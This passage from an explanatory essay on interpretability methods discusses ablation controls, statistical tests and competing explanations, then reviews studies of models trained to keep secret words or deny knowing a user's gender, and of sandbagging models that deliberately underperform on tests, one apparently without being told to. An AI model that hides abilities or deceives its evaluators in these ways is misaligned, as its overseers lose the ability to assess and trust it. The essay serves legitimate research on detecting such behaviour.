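| At least one of three random directions | 8 | 54 |
| Each of the three random directions | 6 | 45 |

Removing the aphasia direction undid all nine lesions, but removing random directions undid the same lesions in 21 of 27 attempts. If an arbitrary removal had that 78% chance of success on every lesion, it would undo all nine about 10% of the time. The result is therefore unsurprising even if the aphasia direction has no special connection with the lesions. Without the random removals for comparison, it would have looked like strong evidence that the lesions acted through that direction. They may still do so, but this test can't establish it.

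The result for one of the nine lesions suggests a more specific link. In Pythia-1B, removing the lesion's own direction undid it, while none of the three random removals did. Across the nine lesions, the classifier's average probability for aphasia was also lower after removing the lesion's own direction (0.001) than after random removals (0.244). But the size of a removal depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction, and the researchers did not record that amount. In the main set, they also added vectors of equal length to the activations at a single layer. Vectors along the lesion's own direction undid the lesion 95% of the time, compared with 91% for random vectors.

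Undoing a lesion seldom restored normal language. Any scorable answer that no longer matched the target type counted as undone. Removing a lesion's own direction in the main set produced 53 such answers, of which the classifier labelled 52 as scrambles and none as healthy speech. In the Minerva study, by contrast, an answer counted as corrected only if it gave one particular name, and removing a random direction produced no corrections.

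The same removals also changed the intact models' answers in all 54 cases. In three settings with Qwen3.5 models, removing the aphasia direction made an intact model's answer look aphasic. In one of these, the classifier's probability for aphasia rose from 0.006 to 0.848. A behaviour that appears after ablation is therefore not necessarily one the model had been suppressing, since the ablation itself may have produced it.

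The lesions show how a search can find an ablation that produces a chosen output. The researchers added heads to each lesion until the classifier gave the target label to the model's answer on one prompt. On other prompts, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers, although most still damaged the models' language. A result on the prompt used to choose the heads is therefore weak evidence that those heads normally suppress the behaviour.

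Random removals are the most direct check if there are many of them and they are similar in size to the chosen one. If one arbitrary removal in five gives the target answer, three random removals will all fail to give that answer about half the time, while twenty will all fail only about 1% of the time. To match the size of the edit, Jiang used random directions along which the activations' variation was within 20% of their variation along the probe direction. This prevents a chosen direction from looking special merely because removing it changes the activations more.

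Another check is to run the same ablation on inputs that lack the supposed hidden content. "The train stopped because" mentions no person whose gender the model could be suppressing. If removing the gender coordinate raises the logit of "she" as much after this prompt as after "Maria put down the phone because", the ablation is promoting the pronoun regardless of what the model represents about Maria.

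## What evidence shows that information was suppressed?

If removing the gender coordinate makes "she" more likely in Maria's sentence but not in the sentence about the train, the researcher can rule out one artefact. The result could still come from a head that suppresses repeated words, a rival answer that lost support or a lucky choice of prompts. A claim of suppression depends on several weaker claims, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

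1. The information is readable from the activations.
2. Ablating a component changes the output.
3. The change is specific to that information.
4. The component normally counteracts the information.
5. The model would express the information without that component in ordinary use.

The claims are ordered by how informative they are about suppression. The experiments don't have to follow this order, since an ablation can change the output even when every probe fails.

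### What each claim needs

To show that information is readable, a probe has to work on new prompts and detect something the model computed, not just something in the wording. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested for this second requirement when predicting whether Llama-3.3-70B would carry out a request or ask a clarifying question first. A probe on the model's activations reached an accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller Llama model that had written none of the responses, because some requests are more ambiguous than others. Part of the remaining gap may come from the larger model representing the prompts in more detail.

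To show that a component affects the output, a researcher should confirm that the edit changed the activations and that more than one replacement value gives the same result. The result also depends on which output is measured. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* ranked the attention heads of Gemma-4-12B by how much the answer shifted when a head's activations were replaced with those from a prompt with a different relation, such as "south" instead of "north". Zeroing the top-ranked heads disturbed the match between the model's and people's answers less than zeroing random heads did. A head can therefore carry information and influence an answer while contributing little to the behaviour under study.

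A change caused by ablation is specific if it depends on both the ablated component and the information. It should be larger than the change from random ablations, disappear on prompts that lack the information, and differ between matched prompts, such as those about Maria and Mario. Unrelated preferences should not change.

Counteraction is harder to establish because an ablation only shows what happens after the component is removed. The component's output must oppose the information's effect in the ordinary run and change sign when the information does, as the late head's output does between Maria and Mario.

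Restoring part of the component's output gives further evidence. Suppose replacing the late head's output with its average over both sentences raises the lead of "she" in Maria's sentence from 0.2 to 3.0. The researcher then restores only the part of the output that differs between Maria and Mario. If the lead returns to 0.2, that part alone is enough to counteract the gender signal. McDougall and colleagues used the same logic for L10H7 in GPT-2 small. They kept only the head's copy suppression, which preserved most of its effect.

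The claim about ordinary use needs evidence from outside the ablation, because users never interact with a model that has a head removed. A researcher can look for natural prompts on which the suppressing component is weak and check whether the information appears in the generated text. The best measure is how often the model writes the answer. The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks is a possible case, since models showed little bias on simple prompts and more on realistic ones. If a component suppresses the bias, it should be less effective on the realistic prompts.

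The table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results allows.

| Pattern of results | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| A probe works on new prompts, but ablation changes nothing | The information is latent. The model may not use it, or the edit may have left a copy |
| The chosen ablation changes the output no more than random ones do | The output is sensitive to damage |
| The chosen ablation has a larger effect than random ones, but the same effect on prompts without the information | The component favours or opposes an answer whether or not the information is present |
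| The hidden answer comes first only because its rival loses support | The rival outweighed it |
| The effect appears only with zero ablation or only at full strength | The effect may be an artefact |
| On new data, the outputs for matched prompts move further apart as the dose increases, and the component opposed this difference in the ordinary run | The component counteracts the information on prompts of this kind |
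| The same, and the model also writes the answer on natural prompts where the component is weak | The model would express the information in ordinary use when the component fails |

### How many random controls are enough?

Suppose a researcher ablates one chosen set of heads and $n$ random sets that match it in size and layer, and $b$ of the random sets have an effect at least as large. If the chosen set were just another random draw, the probability that it would rank this high is

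$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

With $n$ random sets, $p$ cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$, even if none of them matches the chosen set. The minimum is 0.09 with ten random sets and 0.05 with 19. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* used five random sets for each number of heads, so $p$ cannot be lower than 0.17 for any single number of heads. Halawi and colleagues used 100 random sets in their study of false induction heads, so $p$ can be as low as 0.01.

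These values are one-sided and assume the researcher predicted the direction of the effect. Without a prediction, the usual approach is to double $p$, which raises the minimum number of random sets needed to reach 0.05 to 39. Testing many candidates raises it further. Someone who tests 20 directions and reports the best should divide 0.05 by 20, which requires 399 random sets. Runs that produce broken text reduce the number of usable sets.

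A different test compares each answer before and after the ablation and ignores the answers that stay the same. If the ablation had no overall tendency, each changed answer would be equally likely to move either way. The probability that eight answers all change in the same direction, whichever it is, is then

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = 0.008$$

Six changes in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.03, while five and none give 0.06, so at least six changes are needed to get below 0.05. Even one change in the opposite direction can put the result back above 0.05, as seven changes one way and one the other give 0.07.

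A low p-value on this paired test means that the ablation tends to push answers one way, but it doesn't show that a random ablation would have a different effect. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, ablating the "fair" heads in Qwen changed eight answers from fair to unfair and none from unfair to fair, yet the resulting share of unfair answers was within the range produced by ablating random sets of heads.

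### Separate data and advance predictions

Neither test is valid if the researcher uses the same prompts to choose a component and to test it. Suppose that ablating any one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small changes eight answers, and that each change is equally likely to go in either direction. The chance that a particular head changes all eight in the predicted direction is 1 in 256. But if the heads behave independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 43%. If the researcher picks that head and tests it on new prompts, the chance is 1 in 256 again.

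Writing down a prediction in advance helps prevent researchers from fitting an explanation to whatever happened. The prediction should state which answers will change, in which direction, and which prompts should show no change. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* made four predictions from the theory that the attention heads it studied track answer length. The two predictions about the fairness label failed, even though all the earlier correlations had supported the theory.

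Jalal-Kamali studied the clarifying questions using separate data and interventions of varying strength. The prompts were 100 requests with a mild conflict of values, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, and Llama asked for clarification on 42 of them. To find the direction, Jalal-Kamali took the average activation at layer 40 of 80 before clarifying questions and subtracted the average before other responses.

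In the first experiment, Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction on 50 requests and added different amounts of it while the model answered the other 50. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

| Amount added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses asking for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Activations at this layer have a typical length of 12.1, about the same as the largest edits. But even the smallest edits had an effect, and the rate rose at every step. A pathway that only extreme activations switch on would not produce this pattern.

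Jalal-Kamali then removed the direction at every layer, and repeated the experiment with the two halves of the data exchanged. The number of test requests, out of 50, that drew a clarifying question fell from 21 to 9 in the first run and from 23 to 5 in the second. In the first run, the model stopped asking for clarification on 14 requests and started on two ($p = 0.004$). In the second, it stopped on 18 and started on none ($p = 0.000008$). The second run therefore reproduced the effect, and it also yielded a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the first.

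The random controls are weaker. Jalal-Kamali removed only one random direction in each run, which left 19 and 23 clarifying questions, and a single random draw cannot give a $p$ below 0.5. The random edits changed the wording of most responses. But an activation's component along a random direction in 8,192-dimensional space is typically only about 1% of the activation's length. If the component along the fitted direction was much larger, the random edits were too small for a fair comparison.

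The replication shows that the result does not depend on which half of the requests the researcher used to find the direction. Both halves came from the same collection and the same model, so the replication is weaker evidence about other kinds of requests. The study is good evidence that the direction promotes clarifying questions, but the model already asked such questions, so the study wasn't a test for suppressed information.

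### Why several explanations can fit the same data

A result can be replicable and still have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

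- They tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that could run on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each allowed about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.
- They started from two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match was perfect if replacing the neurons' activations always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms.

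In a larger set of experiments, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had only one perfect match, and none had only one interpretation of its circuits. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it further.

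Descriptions of the same behaviour can differ in whether anything is suppressed. For example, XOR is equivalent to "A or B, and not both", which describes a network where one part detects any input and another cancels the answer when both inputs are present. XOR is also equivalent to "A without B, or B without A", which describes two detectors that support the answer, with nothing cancelling it. Both formulas predict the same output for every input, so only evidence from inside the network could favour one of them. If both also fit the internal activations under every available intervention, there is no clear way to decide whether the network suppresses the answer.

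Jalal-Kamali's study contains a milder example. A direction fitted by ridge regression separated clarifying questions from other responses about as well as the difference of averages did. But the ridge directions fitted to the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, so good separation on new data did not identify a unique direction.

Méloux and colleagues do not show that large language models have as many competing explanations as these small networks. They suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since a slightly larger circuit could be correct.

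The effect measured in an ablation study holds whichever explanation of it is right. Removing a head may change "he" to "she" on a set of prompts because the head suppresses gender, repeated words or something else. To show which, a researcher has to name the main alternatives and find an experiment whose result would depend on which one is right. The sentence about Mario, for example, tests whether a head always favours "he". The researcher can then prefer an explanation only over the alternatives that the experiment ruled out.

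### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can check their methods on models whose hidden information they already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Each version had a different word, which never appeared in its training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

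They applied the logit lens at layer 32 while the model gave hints, and averaged each token's probability over the response. Across ten prompts, the secret word was the highest-ranked token at least once for 35% of the models, and in the top five at least once for 75%. The second figure is generous, because five tokens for each of ten prompts amounts to up to 50 guesses per model. Asking the models directly for the word never worked. The most successful method was to have another language model guess the word from the hints, without using the first model's internals. It guessed correctly at least once for 95% of the models.

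*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a later study by many of the same researchers, added two kinds of secret. One model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. Another gave advice suited to one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model tried to guess each secret from different kinds of evidence.

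When the model gave hints, the guesser found the secret word in 42% of trials from the text alone and in 84% when it also had logit lens tokens. With tokens from the original Gemma, which had no secret, its success rate fell to 19%. This control shows that the helpful signal came from the training rather than the prompts.

The methods did much worse when someone asked the model directly for the secret word. The table shows the guesser's success on direct questions. The figures for the encoded instruction are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses. Random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time.

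| Evidence given to the guesser | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Answer and logit lens tokens | 4.1% | 21.4 | 66.2% |
| Answer and descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 1.4% | 26.3 | 87.0% |
| Answer and responses written under added noise | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Answer and the model's continuation of an opening such as "My secret is:" | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
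| Answer and a message the model wrote in the user's role | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

Cywiński and colleagues say the results for the secret word were poor partly because a model can refuse without representing the word internally. The word may be absent from the activations during a refusal, in which case ablating a suppressing component would not reveal it. An ablation test should therefore include prompts that require the model to use the information, such as requests for a hint.

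The training had also strongly suppressed the secret word's English token. Asking for the word in another language, combined with a forced opening, made the model noticeably more likely to reveal it. A researcher who measured only the logit of "gold" could miss the same information in another form.

An earlier draft of this study reported much better results for the logit lens and similar methods on the secret word. The models in that draft were trained only on conversations about the secret, so it appeared throughout their activations even when it was irrelevant. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data removed this unrealistic advantage. The 20 models in the first study may have had the same problem, because their training data contained only hints and denials.

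The forced openings are good evidence that a model can express its secret without any change to its activations. They do not show which component normally prevents this, and neither study ablated particular heads or directions. The models would suit such an experiment. Ablating a head that suppresses the secret should make "gold" more likely in the model whose secret is "gold", but not in models whose secret is "moon" or "flag". If "gold" became equally more likely in all of them, the increase would be a general effect of the ablation and not evidence that the head had been suppressing the secret.

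### Models trained to underperform

A model can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues tested whether random noise would disrupt the underperformance before destroying the ability. They used models instructed to answer wrongly and models that did well only when the prompt contained a password. They added noise to the weights, increasing its strength in about 100 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows the best score with noise divided by the score without it, for five of their experiments.

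| Model and test | Cause of the underperformance | Ratio when trying to do well | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Missing password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Note that a high score would prevent its release | 1.08 | 1.52 |

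Taking the best of hundreds of noisy runs tends to raise the ratios, but the models that were trying to do well had the same advantage and never gained more than 14%. A high ratio can still be misleading on a test with four options. A model told to answer wrongly can score far below the 25% expected from guessing, so noise that made it guess at random would multiply its score without restoring any ability. The mathematics results are more convincing because a random answer is almost never right. Tice and colleagues report that noise restored Mistral Large's full performance, although nobody had told the model to underperform.

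If adding random noise to a model raises its correct answers in mathematics above chance, that is strong evidence of a hidden ability, because random damage is very unlikely to create mathematical ability. Damage can produce a stereotype or a threat much more easily, so those outputs are weaker evidence. The noise affects every part of the model, so the experiment does not show what was suppressing the ability.

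In later tests, however, adding noise to activations did little to reveal the secrets in the table above. The slight improvement came mainly from less coherent text that sometimes contained clues.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardest test, a blinded contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. This team could also give the models distracting habits, such as using double negatives. The other team had to find the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

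The second team first spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly labeling all three models that were not underperforming as underperformers. The probes detected deception in one underperforming model, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

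In another 80 person-hours, the team could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model's abilities had been suppressed. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The researchers tried noise only after the contest, when they already knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues report that noise "showed promise" but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the contest's outcome. They also warn that training may restore performance more easily in password-locked models than in models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.
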